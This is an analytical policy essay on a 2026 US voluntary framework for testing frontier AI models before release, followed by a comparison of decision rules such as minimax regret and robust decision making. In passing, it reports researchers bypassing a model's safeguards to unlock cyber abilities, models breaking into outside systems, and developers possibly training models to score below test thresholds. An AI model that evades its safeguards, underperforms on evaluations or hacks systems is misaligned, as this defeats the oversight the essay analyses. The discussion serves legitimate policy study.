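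The plan depends most on the tests revealing dangerous abilities. If testers wrongly clear a model, nobody will think to choose partners for it or hurry the repairs. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass without review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that further training after a model's main training run can change what it can do at little cost, and recommends checking for such changes. A clean result therefore may not apply to the model's next update.

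### Signposts and actions

The table covers the remaining three steps. Most of the actions are suggestions, though the government has already taken or considered some of them.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable before 2029? | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models do harm only after release | Yes | Yes, and arguably false already | An unreleased model breaks into an outside system | Agree rules for confining and monitoring models inside companies | Set up an urgent reporting channel, with staff able to respond |
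| Thirty days is long enough | Only if developers will not wait longer | Yes | Reviews end with tests unfinished | Hire more testers and let them prepare with the developer before the 30 days begin | Agree in advance how to extend the trusted-partner stage |
| The strongest models stay with companies the government can reach | Yes | Yes, though it holds for now | An open foreign model passes the NSA's threshold | Act against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs | Speed up software repair and test open models as soon as they appear |
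| Those companies keep cooperating | Yes | Yes | A developer releases a covered model without review | Publish the criteria and apply them equally to all developers | Draft a law on mandatory testing, with a right of appeal to the courts |
| Tests reveal the dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Outsiders demonstrate a serious ability that reviewers missed | Test for biological and chemical dangers too, and retest after major updates | Prepare a quick, lawful way to restrict a model after release |

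Section 2 of the order already contains the main hedge for the third assumption, though it presents the work as general cyber defence. If in 2028 anyone could download a foreign model as good at breaking into computers as the best American one, reviewing American releases would no longer achieve much. The government would need to repair software quickly and get good defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all of which the order names. That capacity would take more than a few weeks to build, so the work has to begin before the assumption fails.

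The two actions for the fourth assumption could interfere with each other. Companies that see Congress drafting a mandatory law might cooperate more in the hope of avoiding it, or they might share less information in case a future regulator uses it against them.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two new models on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and nearly two months before the framework was ready. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive work. Events over the next three weeks are therefore evidence about the framework's assumptions, but not about how well it works.

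On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models.

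Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could access the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. They had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

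Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company, the US and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the flaws described in the Amazon report, and several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own product, though it said that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

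The signpost for the fifth assumption in the table appeared within three days of release, but the two sides could not agree on what it meant. Dewar and his colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous to avoid this kind of disagreement. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale for such bypasses only after the dispute. Anthropic's proposal would score each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If both sides had accepted a scale like this in May, they might still have disagreed about the score, but they would have been judging the bypass by the same criteria.

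The letter also broke a sixth assumption, missing from the list of five, that the government itwould keep to the voluntary route. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the action a stark contradiction of the order. Strictly, section 3(c) only prevents officials from using that section to justify licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. But companies had reason to expect that officials would ask them to act before ordering them to, an expectation that lasted ten days. Dewar hoped outsiders would catch omissions like this one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its writer's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that it really set up a system of involuntary preapproval.

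Any official discussion of using export powers on a released model would have been a reasonable signpost for this assumption. Publishing the conditions for using those powers would have been a shaping action, and companies could have hedged by building a way to verify users' nationality. An unnamed White House official described the administration's decision differently, telling Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council.

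The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review cites export rules suggesting that letting a foreign national use a model may not count as "releasing" the technology. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

On June 26 the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

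On June 26, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that Conner cites. So the companies kept cooperating, in some ways more than before. It is hard to tell how much of this was goodwill, because by then OpenAI had seen what could happen to a competitor.

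The two cases are limited evidence about the 30-day assumption. Anthropic and the government needed 18 days to settle one known problem, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. A month may therefore be enough to deal with a danger that somebody has already identified, but neither case shows that it is enough to find one.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called its standards "morally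 binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The accord addresses two weaknesses in the June plan. The June plan assumed that danger begins at release, whereas under the accord companies are to monitor models during training as well as after deployment, and to make sure that models do not hack into other systems. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats. But it does nothing about open models from abroad, and it depends entirely on the companies' cooperation. If they stopped cooperating, both the original plan and the hedges against its weaknesses would fail.

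The accord had no timetable until the White House met the companies on December 3 and announced one. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives the dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment and preventing unexpected access to other systems. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on their board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date.

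These deadlines are better signposts than anything in the June order because they have dates. A company without an auditor on January 1 has missed one. But hiring an auditor reveals little about the quality of the audit. The accord doesn't set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, so a company could meet every deadline with an undemanding auditor.

### What outsiders cannot check

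The government finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Sources told Axios that a covered model must be closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The companies taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the terms, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Smaller developers and allied governments may not know them.

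This secrecy makes most of the signposts in the table useless to the public. Nobody outside can see when a review starts or whether the testers finished. Researchers can test an open Chinese model themselves, but they can't tell whether it passes a classified threshold. If a company releases a model without review, outsiders don't know whether the model was covered. An unreleased model's break-in becomes public only if somebody reports it. The White House task force that Trump announced after the accord may consider requiring such reports by law, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and has 120 days to report to him. Only the signpost for the fifth assumption is largely visible, since anyone with access to a released model can look for abilities the reviewers missed.

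Secrecy also limits this analysis. If the unpublished terms allow agencies to extend a review, for example, then the 30-day assumption matters even less.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing the test questions could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. Neither is a reason to withhold the number of models reviewed, the length of each review or how many developers declined.

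### The case for a voluntary scheme

A voluntary scheme was probably the only kind that Trump could create quickly. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorising it, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. A voluntary framework could also build on what companies were already doing. The America First Policy Institute presents the order as a formal version of programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders access to a model before its public release.

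The James Madison Institute makes a broader case against compulsion. It suggests that developers could share models with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, and that the government could respond to threats through existing channels. It argues that a licensing office would inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Trump has resisted new regulation to stay ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called on the labs to take responsibility themselves.

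The worry about political power is the strongest of these arguments, but the events of June weaken it as a defence of the present scheme. The Commerce Department took a model away from the public without a licensing office, published criteria or a review by other agencies. Companies faced the power that critics of licensing fear, without the public rules and appeals that a licensing law could include. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

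Under such a law, developers could keep submitting models voluntarily, as they do now, and officials would use the legal power only if cooperation failed. A future administration might still abuse that power, as the James Madison Institute fears, but a company could then challenge the decision in court under published criteria. In June, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with a letter that gave no details of the security concern.

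## Choosing by regret when probabilities are missing

Assumption-based planning can show a government where a voluntary testing scheme might fail, but it has no rule for deciding whether to keep the scheme, relax it or replace it with compulsory limits. Choosing the option with the best average value requires a probability for every future. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians and economists proposed several rules that work without probabilities, and RDM takes its idea of regret from one of them.

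In an invented example, a government can wait, introduce adaptable safeguards that it can tighten later, or impose strict limits on AI development now. It considers three futures: slow progress, fast progress with mild harm, and fast progress with severe harm. The payoffs combine AI's benefits and damage on a single scale, where higher is better. The numbers in brackets are regrets, or how far each payoff falls below the best in its column.

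| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast progress, mild harm | Fast progress, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 (0) | 80 (5) | 0 (60) |
| Adaptable safeguards | 85 (15) | 85 (0) | 45 (15) |
| Strict limits | 50 (50) | 50 (35) | 60 (0) |

A strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Manski (2026) observes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option. Here no strategy dominates another, so the government needs a further rule to choose among them.

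### Six rules and three answers

Abraham Wald's maximin rule chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. With V(s, f) again standing for the value of strategy *s* in future *f*, a strategy's worst payoff is its smallest V(s, f) across the futures. The worst payoffs are 0 for waiting, 45 for safeguards and 50 for strict limits, so the rule selects strict limits. The rule is appealing because the government knows the lowest payoff it can receive.

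Minimax regret, which Jürg Niehans proposed in 1948 and Leonard Savage proposed independently in 1951, applies the same caution to regret. The regret of strategy s in future f is R(s, f) = max V(s′, f) − V(s, f), where the maximum covers every available strategy s′. The planner picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 60 for waiting, 15 for safeguards and 50 for strict limits, so the planner chooses safeguards.

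The two rules differ most when one future is bad whatever anyone does. If a disaster costs about the same under every policy, Wald's rule chooses whichever policy is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if it does much worse in every other future. Minimax regret avoids this by subtracting the loss that no policy could have prevented. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Wald's rule led to an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret to 0.329. This advantage is small and comes from artificial problems, but it is consistent with the argument for minimax regret.

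Minimax regret also tends to favour dividing a population between options when that is possible. Suppose treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients, while B cures between 30% and 90%. Under Wald's rule, everyone gets A because its worst case is better. The largest possible regret is 40 points if everyone gets A and 30 if everyone gets B. Under Manski's formula for such cases, 40/(40 + 30), or about 57%, of patients would get B, which reduces the largest regret to about 17 points. A country can't divide a single law this way, but it could try different AI rules in different sectors.

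In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each strategy as α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff), where the planner chooses a weight α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, waiting scores 80, safeguards 77 and strict limits 58, so a government this optimistic would wait. Strict limits score highest when α is below 1/6, and safeguards when it is between 1/6 and 3/4. The choice of α depends on the planner's attitude, and evidence about AI cannot settle it.

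In the 1770s, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating the futures as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. A strategy's score is then the average of V(s, f) over the *n* futures. Waiting averages 60, safeguards about 72 and strict limits about 53. Sinn (1980) defends this rule as filling a gap in Savage's later theory, which requires people to assign probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. Sinn argues that the wise choice under complete ignorance is 1/*n* for each future.

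Martin Starr thought Laplace's answer depended too much on a single set of probabilities. Under his 1966 domain criterion, every possible set gets equal weight, and the best strategy is the one with the highest average payoff under the largest share of sets. In the example, strict limits are best only if severe harm is more than 70% likely, which is true of 9% of the possible sets. Waiting is best if the probability of slow progress exceeds twice the probability of severe harm by more than 25 percentage points, which is true of about 19%. Safeguards are best in the remaining 72%.

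Lempert has described RDM's standard as inspired by Starr's criterion, but RDM usually counts futures instead of sets of probabilities. The analyst sets a threshold *r* and, for each strategy *s*, counts the futures in which the regret R(s, f) is no greater than *r*. With a threshold of 20, safeguards pass in all three futures, waiting passes in two and strict limits pass in one.

| Rule | What it compares | Waiting | Safeguards | Strict limits |
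|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Worst payoff | 0 | 45 | **50** |
| Savage | Largest regret | 60 | **15** | 50 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.8 | Weighted best and worst payoffs | **80** | 77 | 58 |
| Laplace | Average payoff | 60 | **72** | 53 |
| Starr | Share of probability sets won | 19% | **72%** | 9% |
| RDM, threshold 20 | Futures with low regret | 2 | **3** | 1 |

Four of the six rules choose safeguards, but their agreement isn't independent evidence for that choice, because the payoffs make safeguards a good compromise. RDM's result also depends on the regret threshold. At 10, safeguards pass only in the future with mild harm, while waiting passes in two futures and wins. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance in the RDM literature on what counts as small regret. Presumably the decision makers have to choose the threshold.

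The counting rule is an example of what philosophers and engineers call robust satisficing, which means seeking a result that is good enough under the widest set of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a standard of rational choice for cases where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive. But robustness does not require settling for "good enough". Starr's rule is also about robustness, yet under it a strategy gets credit only where it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence of satisficing based on approval voting, in which voters may back every candidate they find acceptable. Each future "votes" for all the strategies that do well enough in it, and the strategy with the most votes wins.

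### How an unchosen option can change the answer

Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, a crash programme that puts most of the country's technical effort into defending against dangerous AI. Its payoff is 10 in either of the milder futures and 100 if severe harm arrives. This raises the best payoff in the severe future from 60 to 100, so every other strategy's regret there rises by 40.

| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast, mild harm | Fast, severe harm | Largest regret |
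|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptable safeguards | 15 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Strict limits | 50 | 35 | 40 | **50** |
| Crash programme | 90 | 75 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret now selects strict limits. The government has changed its choice even though it has learned nothing new about safeguards or strict limits and does not want the crash programme. Decision theorists say that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an unchosen option should not affect the choice among the others.

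The new choice, strict limits, is also hard to defend in itself, because it is not the best strategy under any set of probabilities once the crash programme is available. Safeguards have a higher average payoff than strict limits if the chance of severe harm is below 70%, and the crash programme does if that chance is above 50%, so at least one of them is always better. If the government could divide its effort 60/40 between safeguards and the crash programme, and the payoffs combined in the same proportion, it would get 55, 55 and 67, which is more in every future than the 50, 50 and 60 from strict limits.

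A lobbyist could exploit this weakness. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one future, someone can always make minimax regret select it by adding a specially designed option to the list. Waiting is the best strategy if AI progress is slow, so an industry group that wants the government to wait could propose an investment scheme for older industries that yields 180 if progress is slow and nothing otherwise. With the scheme on the list, the largest regrets become 80 for waiting, 85 for the scheme, 95 for safeguards and 130 for strict limits, so minimax regret selects waiting even if nobody wants the scheme.

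Comparing the options two at a time does not solve the problem, because the resulting preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that across three futures, option A has payoffs of 30, 30 and 0, option B has 10, 40 and 10, and option C has 20, 20 and 20. Minimax regret prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee that uses this rule to eliminate one option at each vote could end up with any of the three, depending on the order of the votes.

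Agencies deciding separately can also reach a different answer from a joint planner. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, going ahead with a project has a regret of 3 in one future, and not going ahead has a regret of 4 in the other. An agency considering only that project would go ahead, because that has the smaller maximum regret. A planner considering two identical projects together would choose only one, because the largest regret is 8 for neither, 4 for one and 6 for both. Doing only one may be a reasonable hedge, but then it is not clear why two agencies should each go ahead.

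The rule is harder to manipulate if regret is measured against the median payoff in each future instead of the best, because an extreme new option moves the median much less. In the example, a planner using this version chooses safeguards whether or not the crash programme is among the options. Anderson and Zachary suggest it for planners who worry about manipulation, though they show that an unchosen project can still change the result in some cases.

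RDM's threshold has the same problem when it uses regret. With the crash programme on the list, safeguards meet the threshold of 20 in two futures instead of three, which leaves them tied with waiting. Counting the futures in which a strategy reaches a fixed payoff would avoid this, because adding an option can't change how the others score. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret. The drawback of a fixed payoff is that it again penalises strategies for futures that are bad whatever anyone does.

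### How extreme futures decide the answer

Suppose the crash programme is no longer an option and severe harm is much worse than the first table assumed, so the payoffs in that future are −1,000 for waiting, −400 for safeguards and still 60 for strict limits. The largest regrets are then 1,060 for waiting, 460 for safeguards and 50 for strict limits, so strict limits are the best choice under the regret rule by a wide margin.

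A government should probably become more careful as the possible harm grows, and Laplace's rule also moves to strict limits. But the regret calculation does not depend on how likely severe harm is, so a government using minimax regret would choose strict limits even if the chance were one in a million. On an average-value calculation, safeguards are better than strict limits if the chance is below about 7%. RDM studies use break-even figures of this kind.

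RDM's counting rule has the opposite weakness. With a threshold of 20, waiting and safeguards each pass in two of the three futures, and strict limits pass in only one. But a loss of 1,060 counts as one failure, just as a loss of 21 would. An analyst who reports only the count would therefore recommend waiting or safeguards, either of which could end in disaster, so the report must also give the size of each failure.

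In a 2015 report, National Grid used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, pricing new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt and lost supply at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme scenarios determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would have made no difference unless one became more extreme than those two.

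They show mathematically that if a plan consists of *n* quantities that can vary smoothly, and the regrets are suitably well-behaved, then at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer. Electricity capacity is one quantity, so two scenarios are enough. A government setting a single threshold for AI testing by minimax regret would be in a similar position, and might discuss at length a dozen intermediate scenarios that could not affect the result. In 2021 a panel of experts appointed by the British government was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Although the planners had avoided arguing over probabilities, they still had to argue over which unlikely scenarios to include.

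All these rules start from a list of possible futures, which Manski calls known unknowns. For AI, analysts could also unknowingly leave a decisive future off that list. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, argues that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible benefits and harms. If so, the largest regret in a table could be smaller than the regret in a future the analysts didn't think of.

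### Why splitting a future matters

Unchosen options don't affect Laplace's rule, but its answer depends on how the planner divides up the futures. Suppose analysts split slow AI progress into four columns, one each for a shortage of chips, a shortage of power, a lack of data and a lack of new ideas. The payoffs are the same in all four, so the analysts have only described one future in more detail. The table now has six columns, and waiting beats safeguards by an average of 80 to about 78. If they instead split severe harm into five columns and leave slow progress as one, strict limits win narrowly.

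The same difficulty affects RDM's counting rule. If a computer runs 1,000 futures and a strategy passes in 800, that figure depends on which futures the analyst sampled. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an early paper on robustness in which Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged that counting acceptable outcomes gives the same result as Laplace's rule if acceptable outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0. The count may therefore depend on probabilities that the analyst never stated. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer, but it is at least a reason not to read "80% of futures" as "an 80% chance".

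*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, explains a theorem by Hurwicz about decision rules that give the same answer however finely the futures are divided. If such a rule also ignores the order of the futures, it can rate two options as equally good even when one is better in some future and worse in none. For example, a planner knows nothing about two futures. Option X scores 0 in the first and 100 in the second, and option Y scores 100 and then 0. The planner has no reason to prefer either. If the planner splits the first future into two identical ones, X scores 0, 0 and 100, and Y scores 100, 100 and 0. Splitting makes no difference under the rule, so the options are still equally good. Order makes no difference either, so Y is as good as an option scoring 0, 100 and 100. The planner must therefore be indifferent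 between 0, 0, 100 and 0, 100, 100.

Any payoff between 0 and 100 in the middle future must then give the same result. From a few such assumptions, Hurwicz proved that only the best and worst cases can matter. This can lead to strange choices. Under his own rule, with a weight of 0.8 on the best case, the crash programme scores 82 and waiting scores 80, although the crash programme's payoff is only 10 in two of the three futures.

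Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turned this conflict into an impossibility theorem. No rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
- Exchanging payoffs between two futures, neither of which is more probable, makes no difference.
- Splitting a future into identical copies makes no difference.
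- An option that dominates another ranks above it.
- If one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

Laplace's rule breaks the condition on splitting. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules break the condition on dominance, and minimax regret breaks the conditions on dominance and on adding options. Gustafsson concludes that the standard objection to Laplace's rule would count against every plausible rule, because they all depend on how people divide up the futures. He considers treating two futures as different only if some possible option would have different results in them, but expects that this would enormously increase the number of futures. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum, had already compared these rules by the conditions they meet, so the originators of RDM worked at an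 institution where researchers had long known that no rule was perfect.

### The objection that planners always have probabilities

Savage provided the strongest case against his own regret rule. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if they assigned probabilities to the possible futures and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value the outcomes. Many economists conclude that a rational planner always has probabilities, at least implicitly. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty on these grounds.

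In the original table, strict limits have a higher average payoff than safeguards only if severe harm is more than 70% likely. A minister who chooses strict limits is acting as if it were that likely, and an expected-utility theorist would ask the minister to state the probability and defend it. On climate change, where the evidence does not fix exact probabilities, the philosopher John Broome similarly recommends estimating them as well as possible and maximising expected value.

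Anderson and Zachary support the objection with a proof about regret. Suppose a planner ranks at least three options by a continuous formula that never treats greater regret as an improvement. If adding or changing one option never affects the ranking of the others, the formula must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who want to use regret without probabilities therefore have to accept that adding or changing one option can change how the others rank.

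Critics also object that minimax regret is extremely averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Anderson and Zachary show that the rule is equivalent to considering every possible set of probabilities, including one that makes the worst future certain, and choosing the strategy whose highest expected regret across those sets is smallest. Few people are that cautious, and following the rule can mean giving up very large benefits to guard against a future that almost everyone considers remote.

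One reply is that people can always produce a probability when pressed, but that does not make it worth acting on. The philosopher Jon Elster imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but nobody would plan around it. Manski adds that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are constructed from a pattern of hypothetical choices and need not bear any relation to the world. The theorem shows how to interpret choices that are already consistent, but a government cannot use it to learn how likely severe harm from AI is, or even whether its own estimate is any good.

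People can reject precise probabilities without being confused. In the best-known problem in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think there are more than 30. No single probability for black fits both choices. Ellsberg called such behaviour deliberate and orderly. He also found that people acted as if bad outcomes were only somewhat more likely than their best estimates, which supports some caution about ambiguity but not the extreme caution of minimax regret.

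Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for robustness rests mainly on a different worry, that a policy that is best under the planner's favourite estimate may be disastrous under others that the evidence equally allows. Serious forecasters differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, so those other estimates are plausible for AI. A planner who follows Broome's advice could use the favourite estimate and still check what happens if it is wrong.

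Planners who would never agree on one probability may agree on a range, which they can use to compare strategies. In the table with the −1000 and −400 payoffs, suppose that officials can agree only that severe harm is no more than 5% likely. They work out the highest expected regret each strategy could have within that range, then choose the strategy for which this figure is lowest. The figures are about 58 for waiting, 37 for safeguards and 50 for strict limits, so they choose safeguards. If they can agree only on an upper bound of 10%, they choose strict limits, because the figure for safeguards rises to about 60. The officials still have to argue about the upper bound, and a dishonest or careless one would do as much damage as a bad estimate.

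Anderson and Zachary recommend a similar approach for electricity, in which planners would define a few core scenarios and treat each extreme scenario as less likely than the core scenario it came from. Lempert, Popper and Bankes also allow for this approach in RDM, by testing strategies against many sets of probabilities as well as many futures.

RDM's developers also reply that they don't use regret as an automatic rule. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. On that view, the faults of minimax regret matter less, because a person would notice that an irrelevant option or a one-in-a-million future had changed the answer. This defence is reasonable if officials see the whole table, but it fails if they see only the name of the "most robust" strategy.

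There is little evidence about which rule leads to better decisions in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is recent and often used to plan for outcomes decades away, so nobody has yet been able to observe its long-run results. The case for robust rules therefore rests mostly on whether the reasoning behind them seems sound.

### When a worst-case rule is justified

*Dark Speculation* uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on Knightian uncertainty in its argument about AI. Sunstein has asked when regulators should follow Wald's rule. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that the rule is suitable when three conditions hold together: the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions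 to defend a form of the precautionary principle. In his example, option A pays $100 or gets you shot, while option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B is the sensible choice.

Sunstein observes that the rule is almost trivial in such cases, because avoiding the disaster costs almost nothing. Real regulation to prevent disasters is usually expensive. Eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. A country that spent heavily to remove each of many uncertain catastrophes could run out of money for dangers that are less extreme but 90% likely.

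Sunstein rejects some objections, however. Some economists argue that Wald's rule makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes the probabilities are available, when the rule is meant for cases where they aren't. He also argues, against Friedman, that such cases exist. An observer could calculate subjective probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty, and so may people. He concedes that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, since officials can often say that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%.

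Sunstein proposes a rough comparison of costs and benefits that doesn't need exact probabilities, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Wald's rule would ban the technology, but Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably allow it if a $10 million loss is tolerable. The rule is most attractive when one option has a far worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and regulators lose little by being cautious. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when regulators can't assign probabilities to a catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

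In the original table, this test counts against Wald's choice, strict limits. They guarantee 50 instead of the 45 that safeguards guarantee, but they give up 35 points in each of the milder futures. With the changed payoffs, strict limits still give up 35 points in those futures but avoid a result that is 460 points worse. Sunstein's test would then favour them, provided that the −400 describes a realistic danger. Gardiner himself adds this condition, because otherwise anyone could win an argument by imagining a worse disaster.

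## Robust decision making, from framing to revised strategies

A payoff table with three futures is enough to compare decision rules, but someone has to work out the payoffs, and the table may not include the best strategy. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts calculate the payoffs with a computer model and use the failures they find to design a better strategy. Lempert and colleagues name assumption-based planning as a key inspiration for RDM.

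### Framing the decision

Analysts begin by sorting what they know about a decision under four headings, labelled X, L, R and M. The table shows how Lempert and colleagues filled them in for their 2003 study of ways to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. The last column gives an invented example about AI.

| Heading | Meaning | 2003 study | Invented AI case |
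|---|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Factors outside the decision makers' control | Economic growth, the cost of cutting pollution, how much damage the environment can absorb | How fast AI abilities grow, how long officials take to tighten a rule |
| L: levers | Actions that decision makers could take soon | Policies that reduce pollution per unit of output, near-term targets | Testing, spending on defences, limits on development |
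| R: relationships | How the levers and uncertainties produce results | The equations of a simple simulation called Wonderland | Equations linking abilities, rules and damage |
| M: measures | Standards for ranking the results | Income, length of life, environmental quality | Economic gains, damage, medical progress |

A strategy is a combination of levers. A future is one set of values for the uncertainties and one version of the relationships, since analysts can be unsure of the equations as well as the numbers. In the AI case, they may not know the number for how fast abilities will grow. They may also disagree about whether the equations should have AI systems that do research speed up progress further. They can write both versions into the model and add a switch that selects one.

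The measures let people with different goals use the same analysis. Lempert and colleagues scored each run in four ways. Two scores covered only the rich countries and two covered the whole world, and one score in each pair included environmental quality. They looked for a strategy that did well on all four. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes RDM as analysis with multiple objectives as well as multiple scenarios.

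### Running each strategy in many futures

Steven Bankes, one of the three RAND researchers behind the 2003 study, pointed out in 1993 that when too much is unknown, a modeller has to guess at the missing details, so each run shows only how the world would behave if the guesses were right. Analysts run an exploratory model many times, with different guesses, to see what each set implies.

Analysts judge such a model by the variety of futures it can produce. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible unless existing knowledge rules it out, and they would rather include a doubtful future than leave out one that matters. If a strategy fails only in a doubtful future, people can examine that future and delete it if it makes no sense, but they can't learn from a future the model never produced.

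Ten uncertain factors with ten possible values each would make ten billion futures, too many for even a fast computer to run. Analysts therefore take a sample, often with a technique called Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 1,000 futures, they divide the range of each factor into 1,000 equal slices and draw one value from every slice, so that the sample covers the whole range. They then shuffle each factor's values and combine them at random with those of the other factors. Under deep uncertainty, analysts usually treat all values within a range as equally likely, according to *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019). They make this assumption for convenience, and it causes problems later.

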